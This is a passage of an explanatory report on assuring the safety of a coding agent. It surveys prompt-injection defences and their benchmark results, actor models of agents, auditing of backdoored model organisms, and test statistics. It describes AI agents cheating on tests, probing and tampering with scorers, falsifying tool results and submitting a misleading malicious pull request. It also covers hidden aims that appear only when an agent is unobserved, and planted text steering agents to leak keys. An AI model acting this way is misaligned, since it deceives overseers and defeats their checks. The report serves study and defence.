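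FIDES hides an untrusted message from the planner, the model that chooses the actions, so that the message doesn't taint everything after it. The planner gets a placeholder, which it can pass to other tools without reading the contents. It can also have a separate model with no tools read the message and answer a question. If the design limits the answer to yes or no, at most one bit of untrusted information reaches the planner, and a policy may allow that. The coding agent could ask which of 16 modules a bug report concerns, which lets through four bits. A hostile report could cause the answer to be the wrong module, but it could not pass a command to the planner. Writing the fix usually requires more detail, and the planner then has to open the placeholder and accept the untrusted label.

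CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is stricter. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any tool output. Untrusted data can supply values to that program but can't add steps to it. The planner must therefore know in advance what each tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the tool descriptions needed extra documentation for this. Writing the whole program in advance works much better for a task like "send this file to Alice" than for fixing a bug the agent hasn't found yet.

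Costa and colleagues also measured FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an agent without protection and not once when FIDES enforced its policies. The cost in completed tasks was considerable even without an attack:

| Type of task | No protection | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
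| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust policy forbids. Other losses came from the model's mistakes with placeholders. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. No attacks succeeded, but Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a clean test of the mechanism, but it leaves open whether a company that doesn't know where attacks will come from would label its data correctly.

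### What later tests found

Several groups re-ran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2026. Most were presenting systems of their own, so they had a stake in the comparisons. The table gives results from Hempel and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1, and from *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran the published code of both systems through adapters.

| Tests by | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
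|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | No protection | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| | Their own, KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| | Its own | 0.6% | 60.8% |

In both sets of tests, CaMeL blocked nearly every attack but lost many tasks. The size of the loss is less certain. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the losses in the original FIDES and CaMeL papers at up to 30%, well below the gap in Hempel and colleagues' test. Differences in tool documentation could explain part of this, because CaMeL's planner depends heavily on it. Progent's results vary with who writes the rules. In a comparison with hand-written policies, *Bounded Agents* (2026) observed no successful attacks on Progent. An assessor citing a figure for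 Progent should therefore check which rules it was enforcing.

The scoring adds some noise. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), whose system uses a programming language's type checker to enforce similar restrictions, recorded one successful attack with one model in the travel tasks. An attacker had planted praise for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent booked hotel A, as the user had asked, but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack.

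AgentDojo's standard attack may also be losing its value as a test. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried it 20 times on each of two current models without protection, and it never succeeded. With no successful attacks to prevent, a strict list of approved payees only reduced completed tasks, from 100% to 80%, by blocking a legitimate first payment to someone new. Twenty attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of several percent, and the attack did not adapt. Hempel and colleagues used a language model to rewrite attacks over six rounds to get past the defence. Of these attacks, 8.8% succeeded against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. That agent ran on the older GPT-4o-mini, so neither study shows how a current model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

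The AgentDyn benchmark uses open-ended tasks, which are closer to the coding agent's work. Few attacks succeeded when the agent was protected by Progent, but it completed only 5.8% of its tasks under attack. It completed 37.1% with KAIROS and 55.5% without protection.

### Which rules a guard can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a guard that follows a single run step by step, and can intervene only by stopping it, can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a specific step, and nothing later in the run can undo the breach. "No merge without approval" is an example, since the breach happens at the merge and the guard can refuse that call.

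The rule "The agent tells the security team about every vulnerability it finds" is different because no finite record can prove a breach. However long the agent has stayed silent, it might still report the vulnerability later. A deadline would make a breach detectable, but stopping the agent at the deadline wouldn't send the report. The company can turn part of this duty into a prohibition by having the guard refuse any pull request until a report exists, but an agent that finds a vulnerability and then abandons the task would still leave the security team uninformed. To guarantee the report, the company needs another program to send it, such as one that forwards every security scan result.

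Secrecy also falls outside Schneider's class. Whether a pull request reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have written something else if the secret had been different, and no single run can show that. FIDES uses labels to enforce a substitute rule that blocks direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger rule that would cover such inferences because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

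A guard that can delay actions as well as refuse them can enforce more than one that can only refuse them. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a guide from an outside source tells the agent to install a small script that runs whenever it saves a change to the repository. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. KAIROS lets the agent continue with a temporary copy of its files that contains the script. When the script runs, it tries to send a private key to an outsider. KAIROS blocks this and discards the script. If nothing suspicious had happened, KAIROS would have released the script into the real repository.

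The guard asks a second language model, or a person, to decide the cases that its written policy leaves open. A version that refused all these cases was no more secure on AgentDojo, within the variation between runs, and completed 42.7% of tasks instead of 85.1%. These tests used simulated tools, so they measured the decision procedure but not the virtual machine meant to surround the agent. The guard can delay some decisions, but it must decide at once if the agent needs the reply to a request before it can continue. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

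### Harm from permitted actions

Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Bhattarai and Vu single out agents that read untrusted input, have access to private data and can act on the outside world. An agent without private data has little to leak, and one that cannot reach outsiders has no direct way to leak what it has. The coding agent has all three properties if a single deployment handles both ordinary and security bugs, which is another reason to handle them in separate deployments.

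An agent's permissions can also combine with those of other programs, so an assessor who reads only the agent's own permissions would miss some of what it can do. For example, a build job that runs code from the agent's branches runs it with the job's permissions and network access. If the job holds the key that releases software to customers, the agent can trigger a release by writing the release commands into a branch, even though it has no permission to release anything itself.

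Even a single permitted action can be wrong. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, separates dangers that show in the text of a command, such as deleting an entire disk, from dangers that depend on its purpose. An engineer who is debugging and a thief may ask for the same stored password in the same words. Yang wrote additional rules for cloud software and tested them on new cases. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but didn't change for databases, monitoring or the software supply chain, where purpose matters most. Language models that judged the same actions were right about 84% of the time. Yang worked alone and built the test sets, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. The central argument doesn't depend on these figures, since a fixed rule must give the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

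Labels partly answer Yang's argument by giving the rule more input. A guard can treat an address labelled as coming from a stranger's e-mail differently from the same address in the user's request. This doesn't help when the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says. The attacks that still got past KAIROS in the adaptive test exploited tasks of this kind, and the second model treated the planted instruction as authorised. Labels also don't detect mistakes the model makes without being attacked. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover a model that misunderstands its task. If the coding agent misreads a bug report and weakens a password check, every label and permission may still be correct.

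### Human approval as a permission

When an agent asks a person to confirm an action, the person's approval permits only that action. The person can consider purpose, which written rules handle badly. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), written by two Microsoft engineers about an agent that operates cloud services, treats human review as the right boundary for irreversible actions with serious consequences. It also warns that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still running the system "one click at a time".

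Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons between protected and unprotected agents should count requests for approval, because companies rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without asking. They tested an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini on the AgentDojo tasks. When it asked before every consequential action, it needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. When it used labels and asked only if a call broke a policy, it needed 32.4. FIDES reduced the number to 18.8. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, also plans its work to avoid breaking policies. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

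PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But a person who overlooks one hostile line and endorses the e-mail removes the trust policy's protection from every action that follows.

The number of requests matters because people may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues cite usability research from 2011 and 2016 on confirmation fatigue, in which frequent security prompts lead people to approve without careful thought. They don't measure this fatigue in their own experiments. They count requests on tasks without attacks and assume that a person would approve the legitimate calls and stop the hostile ones. In the Progent tests on AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded when every expansion was approved automatically, and none succeeded with a careful human reviewer. The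 difference was small because the rules blocked most attacks before anyone had to decide. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, which also gives a reviewer less reason to tire. A careless reviewer would let far more attacks through where approval is the main defence.

A company could test whether its reviewers still pay attention by inserting a few harmful requests, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject. The approval rate is a poor measure of attention when hostile requests are rare. For example, if the coding agent sends 500 requests a year and one is hostile, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The same test works for pull requests, where the reviewer's approval is the last permission a change needs before it reaches the main code.

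## Models of the agent as an actor

The coding agent's permissions let it propose almost any change to the code, and a reviewer may miss a harmful one. How often it proposes harmful changes depends on its capabilities and tendencies. The company has observed it on some tasks, but needs an actor model to predict how it will act on others.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this way of predicting behaviour in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess computer as an example. In principle, people could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but with a good program both methods are impractically laborious. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. People can adopt it because it works, without deciding whether the computer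 is conscious. If the computer makes a move that no sensible player would make, they can go back to reasoning from the program's design.

### What an actor model adds to an argument

An actor model determines which untested situations count as similar to the tested ones. Suppose the coding agent has passed 500 tests on simple bugs reported by the company's own staff. If it means well but makes mistakes, these passes are weak evidence about how it will handle harder bugs. If it obeys instructions hidden in reports, they are weak evidence about how it will handle reports from hostile strangers, even when the bugs are simple. If it seeks a high score, the value of the passes as evidence depends on whether the tests ever made cheating worthwhile.

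The model also shows which tests are worth running, because a test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Huang proves more generally that if two cases look identical to a checker but differ in the fact at issue, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Finally, an actor model suggests which constraints the agent will try to get past, and so where the company should focus its effort.

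| Hypothesis | Expected behaviour of the coding agent | Constraints under pressure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cause the harm | Fails even when someone trains it for the task and tells it to try | None that it could defeat | It succeeds at a simpler version of the harmful task |
| Well-meaning but error-prone | Makes more mistakes on harder bugs, whether or not anyone is watching, and reports those it notices | Any of them, by accident | Its mistakes consistently favour one outcome, or it hides them |
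| Steered by hostile text | Works normally until a report contains a planted instruction | Those protecting whatever the attacker wants | It does the same harm without the planted text |
| Seeking a high score by any available means | Takes shortcuts when it can't fix a bug honestly | The project's tests, the automatic checks and the reviewer's judgement | It admits failure although an easy shortcut would have scored better |
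| Playing a learned character | Shows the same traits in unrelated tasks | Those that such a character would find unreasonable | A trait it shows in one task is missing from closely related ones |
| Pursuing hidden aims | Behaves well unless it expects to succeed undetected | Monitoring, secrets and its own permissions | It passes up good opportunities that it takes to be real |

Several of these models can be true at once. Inability concerns what the agent can do, and most of the others concern what it tends to do. The learned-character hypothesis explains where those tendencies come from, and the character could be honest, careless or scheming. The choice of model also affects other parts of the argument. For example, an agent with hidden aims would look for changes that both the scanner and the reviewer miss, so the errors of the two checks would no longer be independent.

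### Inability and trustworthiness

Two of the standard arguments for AI safety depend on actor models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines an inability argument as the claim that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without monitoring. It defines a trustworthiness argument as the claim that a system reliably behaves as intended, even though it could cause a catastrophe. The paper also describes control arguments, which depend on restrictions and monitoring, and deference arguments, which depend on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

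An inability argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists ways to cause a particular harm. The team then designs simpler practice tasks that any system capable of the harm should be able to do. The developer trains the system specifically for those tasks, because failure without this training might only reflect a poor prompt or a lack of effort. If the system still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues thought the hardest premise to justify was that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself.

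*Safety Cases* predicted that developers would rely first on inability arguments and later on control and trustworthiness. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected early cases to use inability arguments, which had relatively well-established methods. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argued that inability and control arguments would eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, leaving trustworthiness arguments.

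By 2026 inability arguments had become narrower. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises a study of four AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that models had the "means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start small unauthorised operations of their own inside these companies. But its tester at Anthropic found that the models were still too poor at key steps to do meaningful damage. The next model may manage those steps, and this inability argument would then no longer hold.

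For the coding agent, an inability argument might support the claim that a weak model cannot break out of the virtual machine. It is little help against harmful changes that pass review, since an agent that can repair subtle faults can probably introduce them too. The company needs a trustworthiness argument for that loss, and Clymer and colleagues identify two main obstacles to making one. These are distribution shift, where real use differs from the tests, and what they call black swans, rare inputs that cause severe misbehaviour. Suppose one bug report in 5,000 has this effect. A set of 500 randomly chosen tests would have only about a 10% chance of including such a report, but the agent would receive about two a year.

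### Telling error, manipulation and score-seeking apart

A single incident often fits several hypotheses. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent may have an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's classifier defaults to ordinary error in uncertain cases. This is reasonable, but the study points out that error becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

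The company can learn more than an outside observer because it can run the task again with one thing changed. If the cause was a misunderstanding, clearer instructions should reduce the deletions. If they don't, and the agent mostly deletes tests that its code would have failed, score-seeking is a better explanation. Hostile text is the easiest cause to isolate, because the company can give the agent the same bug report with and without a planted instruction and compare the results. This comparison doesn't cover attacks that the testers didn't think of.

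The best-documented case of score-seeking is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. This differs from OpenAI's first account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

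Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way because of a flaw in the benchmark. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research researcher who took part and published a summary under the same title, reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some wanted shared infrastructure and credentials, or solutions to particular tasks. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the most severe examples was a malicious pull request with a misleading description.

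Hiding the answers better should help if agents want the answers, but agents that want the score will try to influence anything that determines it. For the coding agent, this includes the project's tests and the reviewer's impression of the work, and the danger is greatest with bugs it can't fix. The company could test this by giving the agent bugs that can't be fixed and an easy way to make the tests pass, then repeating the exercise after telling the agent that an honest report of failure earns full marks. A score-seeking agent that believes this should stop cheating, whereas an agent that doesn't realise it is taking a forbidden shortcut should behave much as before.

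METR's interpretation rests partly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and such text can omit or misstate what drives an action. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results, always on a small scale. But the agents' behaviour also supports METR's interpretation, because they continued after they could produce the answers and would have had little reason to do so if they had only wanted those answers.

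Training records could show where such a motive came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish how motives arose from training and deployment conditions. Evidence that a developer rewarded passing scores without checking how the model achieved them would support the score-seeking hypothesis before anyone ran a test. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't see training records, so it has to ask the developer or rely on an outside investigator.

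### A character learned in training

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a broader account of where an agent's dispositions come from. A language model first learns to predict text written by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. To do this well, it has to simulate them. Further training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant and which users mostly interact with. The three Anthropic researchers credit earlier writers with the idea and collect the evidence for it.

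This account predicts how training in one area affects behaviour elsewhere. If a developer trains a model to give a certain reply, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give it. In one set of experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm humans. This broader effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The same code suggests a malicious character when written unasked but an obedient one when written on request.

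This makes small acts of dishonesty by the coding agent more important. If training has rewarded the agent for quietly weakening tests, the hypothesis predicts that it may also write misleading descriptions of its pull requests. The company could check the descriptions even if the tests that worried it are no longer in use.

Evidence from models' internal activity supports part of this account. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the spread of bad behaviour after narrow training. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training had strengthened a character already represented in the model. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for this account look stronger than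 it is.

Other observations fit less well. In one experiment, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user would give it a probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a water supply if it landed tails. When the researchers let the model finish the user's sentence announcing the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the model from which Sonnet 4.5 was trained usually gave each result about half the time. The sentence was the user's, so either the Assistant's preferences also affect text that isn't its own or the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own.

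Marks and colleagues leave open how well the character predicts the system's behaviour. At one extreme, the model only simulates the character, so knowing the character is enough to predict the system. At the other, the model plays the character for purposes of its own and could drop it. They think that much more training after pretraining could make the character less useful for predicting the system, although they noticed no such decline during 2025.

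A system could also mislead people without simulating a dishonest character. For example, a model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics might simulate someone who knows and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. An auditor looking for signs of lying could find them in the first case but not in the second, even though the answers would be the same.

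### Looking for hidden aims inside the model

Behavioural tests are least able to rule out hidden aims, because an agent with such aims would behave well whenever it expected someone to be watching. An agent might also behave differently in tests because it has picked up habits from the peculiarities of test questions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the tests alone cannot distinguish these two causes. Researchers have therefore tried to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving text and producing a reply.

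Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a language model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the original activation. The text can still be wrong in some details, and some explanations mention things that don't appear in the conversation.

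Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditor had to find the single cause behind them. With the method, but without access to the data used to implant the motivation, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without the method, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. A positive finding deserves follow-up, but because the auditor still missed the motivation at least 85% of the time, a clean audit is only weak evidence that an agent has no hidden aims.

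Models with a planted flaw, called "model organisms" after the laboratory animals used in biology, make such measurements possible because researchers know what an auditor should find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 of these models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and each trained not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated varied passages for the model to complete. Tools that read or changed activations did less well than the best prompting tools.

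The results depended heavily on how the model had learned the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from examples. Nobody knows which group an accidental flaw in the coding agent would resemble, so the company can't use any of these percentages as its own chance of finding such a flaw.

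### Can activations show that an agent recognises a test?

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, applied the approach to whether a model recognises that it is in a test. Asking the model afterwards doesn't show what it recognised at the time, and its written reasoning may not mention the test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign, which then served as a label on each answer for whether the model believed it was in a test.

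They first checked that the label meant what they intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers with the label rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the instructions said the session was an evaluation. Without that statement, the model relied mainly on features typical of exam questions. It labelled 99.7% of its answers on a general-knowledge test, but almost none on two tests of agents. The experiment is therefore more informative about quizzes than about the coding agent's work.

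Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They compared ten linear probes (simple formulas based on a direction in the activations), 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None worked reliably, and the methods didn't consistently beat chance. The researchers had expected this to be fairly easy because the model under study relied on conspicuous cues.

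*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems more encouraging. Its probes scored above 0.7 in every model tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the probes distinguished test inputs from deployment inputs, and a model's activations can reflect differences between two sets of texts without the model having recognised a particular text as a test. Such a probe can therefore suggest that the coding agent has information that distinguishes tests from deployment, but it can't show that a given test went unrecognised.

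Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules. On average, the models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. In a second collection of 19 models, a simple method for reading activations tended to work better when a model's general knowledge stayed closer to the original's (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one. A tool might also detect a planted flaw but miss a natural one, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in the activations that a natural flaw would not.

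### How much a passed test should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far test results should shift belief between hypotheses. Suppose, for illustration, that the company gives 5% weight to hypothesis C, that the coding agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. It gives the other 95% to a rival, R, which says that the agent always passes. After some results, the weight on C is

P(C | results) = 0.05 × P(results | C) / [0.05 × P(results | C) + 0.95 × P(results | R)]

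The agent now passes 50 tests that it recognises as tests. It was certain to pass them under either hypothesis, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and the weight on C stays at 5%, however many such tests the agent passes.

Next, the agent passes ten tests that it doesn't recognise. Suppose that under C the agent has a 1/2 chance of misbehaving in each such test, independently of the others. The chance of ten passes is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, under C, and still 1 under R. The weight on C falls to about 0.005%. A sceptic who started at 50% would still be at 50% after the 50 recognised tests, but would fall to about 0.1% after these ten.

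This strong result depends on the assumptions. The table keeps the 5% starting weight and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the ten tests | Weight on C after ten passes |
|---|---|
| None recognised; C predicts misbehaviour in half | 0.005% |
| None recognised; C predicts misbehaviour in one in 20 | 3.1% |
| Each test has a separate 20% chance of being recognised | 0.03% |
| There is a 20% chance that a shared clue gave all ten away | 1.0% |

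An agent with hidden aims that waits for an unusually good opportunity belongs in the second row, and passing ten ordinary tests is hardly any evidence against this possibility. The last row matters because testers often build all their tests from one template, which can give the agent a shared clue that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that we can't yet tell from activations whether an agent has noticed such a clue. Varying the templates, or using copies of real past bug reports, would make a shared clue less likely.

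The rival hypothesis, R, is also too simple, because under R the agent never fails. A single failure would rule out R and put all the weight on C, even though the agent might just have made a mistake. If R instead allows failures in 10% of tests, one failure in an unrecognised test raises the weight on C from 5% to about 21%. The company would then have reason to investigate, but not to conclude that the agent is deceiving it.

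The same rule applies to audits. If an audit finds a hidden aim 15% of the time when one exists and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a hidden aim only from 5% to about 4.3%.

### Objections to treating an agent as an actor

Dennett argues that words like "aim" and "motive" are justified when they predict behaviour, in reply to critics who object that they attribute a human mind to a program. When the company calls its agent score-seeking, it predicts that the agent will edit tests and claims nothing about feelings. Marks and colleagues go further and argue that describing the simulated character in human terms is reasonable even if the model itself is nothing like a person. But human comparisons mislead when a model fails in ways that people don't. For example, a model that is good at mathematics may still state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.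 An assessor should therefore not assume that an agent that handles difficult bugs will also handle easy ones.

An agent's decisions can sometimes be checked without making claims about its beliefs. Huang, for example, checks whether the information in an agent's recorded context still supports the action it is about to take. This can expose a bad decision on a particular task, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do on a task that nobody has run.

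An agent's behaviour shifts with context, so another objection is that it has no stable character to describe. The harm rates that Feng and colleagues measured in different harnesses show how large the shift can be. Marks and colleagues also cite research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual Assistant behaviour. The company can address this objection by limiting its hypothesis to a named deployment and stating how context affects the agent's behaviour. For example, it can test the prediction that an agent is "careful with these instructions, but more likely to take shortcuts after several failed attempts". If every new context requires a new description, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything, and the company should rely on constraints that don't depend on it.

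The most serious objection is that such hypotheses can be fitted to any result. Someone who suspects hidden aims can treat a failed test as proof of them and a passed test as evidence that the model is concealing them. The learned-character account has a similar problem. Marks and colleagues attribute several bizarre errors to a model trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. This may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour.

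The remedy is to write down before a test how probable each hypothesis makes each result. If the agent passes, a hypothesis that gave passing and failing equal chances loses half its weight relative to a rival that firmly predicted the pass. This doesn't help with a version of the hidden-aims hypothesis that predicts perfect behaviour in every test the company could run, because no result would count against it. The company can still limit the damage if that version is true, for example by preventing the agent's account from merging its own changes.

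## Behavioural tests and what a finite number of runs shows

Whatever kind of actor the coding agent is, the company's main evidence that the agent seldom proposes harmful changes is a count of failures in a sample of test runs. The strength of that evidence depends on where the tasks came from, how the testers judged the runs, and how closely the test resembled the agent's real work.

### From a task to a verdict

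A test needs a requirement specific enough that an outsider can tell when the agent breaks it. "Writes safe code" is too vague, but "does not weaken a security check without saying so in the pull request" can be judged from the files.

The choice of tasks depends on what the testers want to learn. To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, they should draw tasks at random from the kind of work it will receive. To discover how it can fail, they should choose tasks where failures are likely, but then the share of runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

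*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system that automates the search for failures. VERA builds lists of harms, attack methods and environments from the research literature, and a language model combines one item from each into a specific case, such as exposing a repository's passwords through a code-hosting service. A script sets up the same starting state for every run, and a program checks afterwards whether the harm occurred. Each case also has a harmless version for comparison. On four agent products, attacks succeeded 93.9% of the time on average when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tool results. Because these attacks were designed to make the products fail, the success rate is little evidence of how often they do harm in ordinary use.

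During the run, the testers record every tool call, what the tool returned and, if they altered the reply, what the agent saw instead. They also save the final state of the files and services. VERA leaves out the agent's written reasoning because many products don't reveal it. A company that can see the reasoning should keep it, since it may show that the agent recognised it was being tested.

A program, a person or a language model can then judge the run. Programs are exact when the requirement concerns files or logs, but deciding whether a change weakens security often takes judgement. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes one way to make a language model's verdicts easier to check. Each "probe" applies a written rubric to one question, such as whether a cited source supports a claim, and stores its verdict with the reasons. A similar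 probe could compare the coding agent's description of a pull request with the code. But NIST's probes check only factual support, so an accurate description of a dangerous change would pass.

### Rule-breaking on the way to a good result

Suppose the coding agent fixes a bug and its code passes a hidden set of tests. A judge that looks only at the code would call this a success, even if the record shows that the agent broke the rules by finding and reading the tests first.

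The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. It counts an action as cheating if the agent takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task or breaking its rules. Every model AISI tested for this tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A judge therefore has to examine what the agent did at each step.

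Testers can also make the opposite mistake of treating every attempt as a harm. If the coding agent tries to contact a forbidden address and the network filter stops it, no secret has leaked. The attempt still matters for an actor model, so testers should record attempts and completed harms separately.

Once testers have found cheating, they have to decide how to score it, and the decision can change the result enormously. METR (2026) measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The same runs produced three very different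 results:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

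The coding agent's failure rate could depend on the scoring rule in the same way. If the agent cheats in 30 of 3,000 runs and does nothing else wrong, the company could report 30 failures in 3,000 runs or, by leaving those runs out, none in 2,970. The company should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results. Since the claim is about how the agent behaves, cheating should count as a failure.

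### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the agent fails each task with probability p, and the testers run n tasks drawn independently from its real work. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

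The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows about ten failures over the coding agent's 10,000 tasks a year. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the company would need 30,000 clean runs.

The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 such test series would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on how plausible each rate was before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

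The evidence is still useful after a single failure. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%. But when engineers fix the cause, they create a new deployment that is fitted to those 3,000 tasks. Even if it passes all of them on a rerun, the engineers need new tasks to establish its bound.

### Repeated scenarios and missed failures

Testers often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times, because writing a good scenario takes much more work than repeating it. The repeats aren't independent. If a scenario contains no trap that this agent would fall into, 30 clean runs of it show little more than one or two would.

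Survey statisticians correct for the same problem when they interview several people from one village. With m runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between the results of two runs of the same scenario, the effective sample is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

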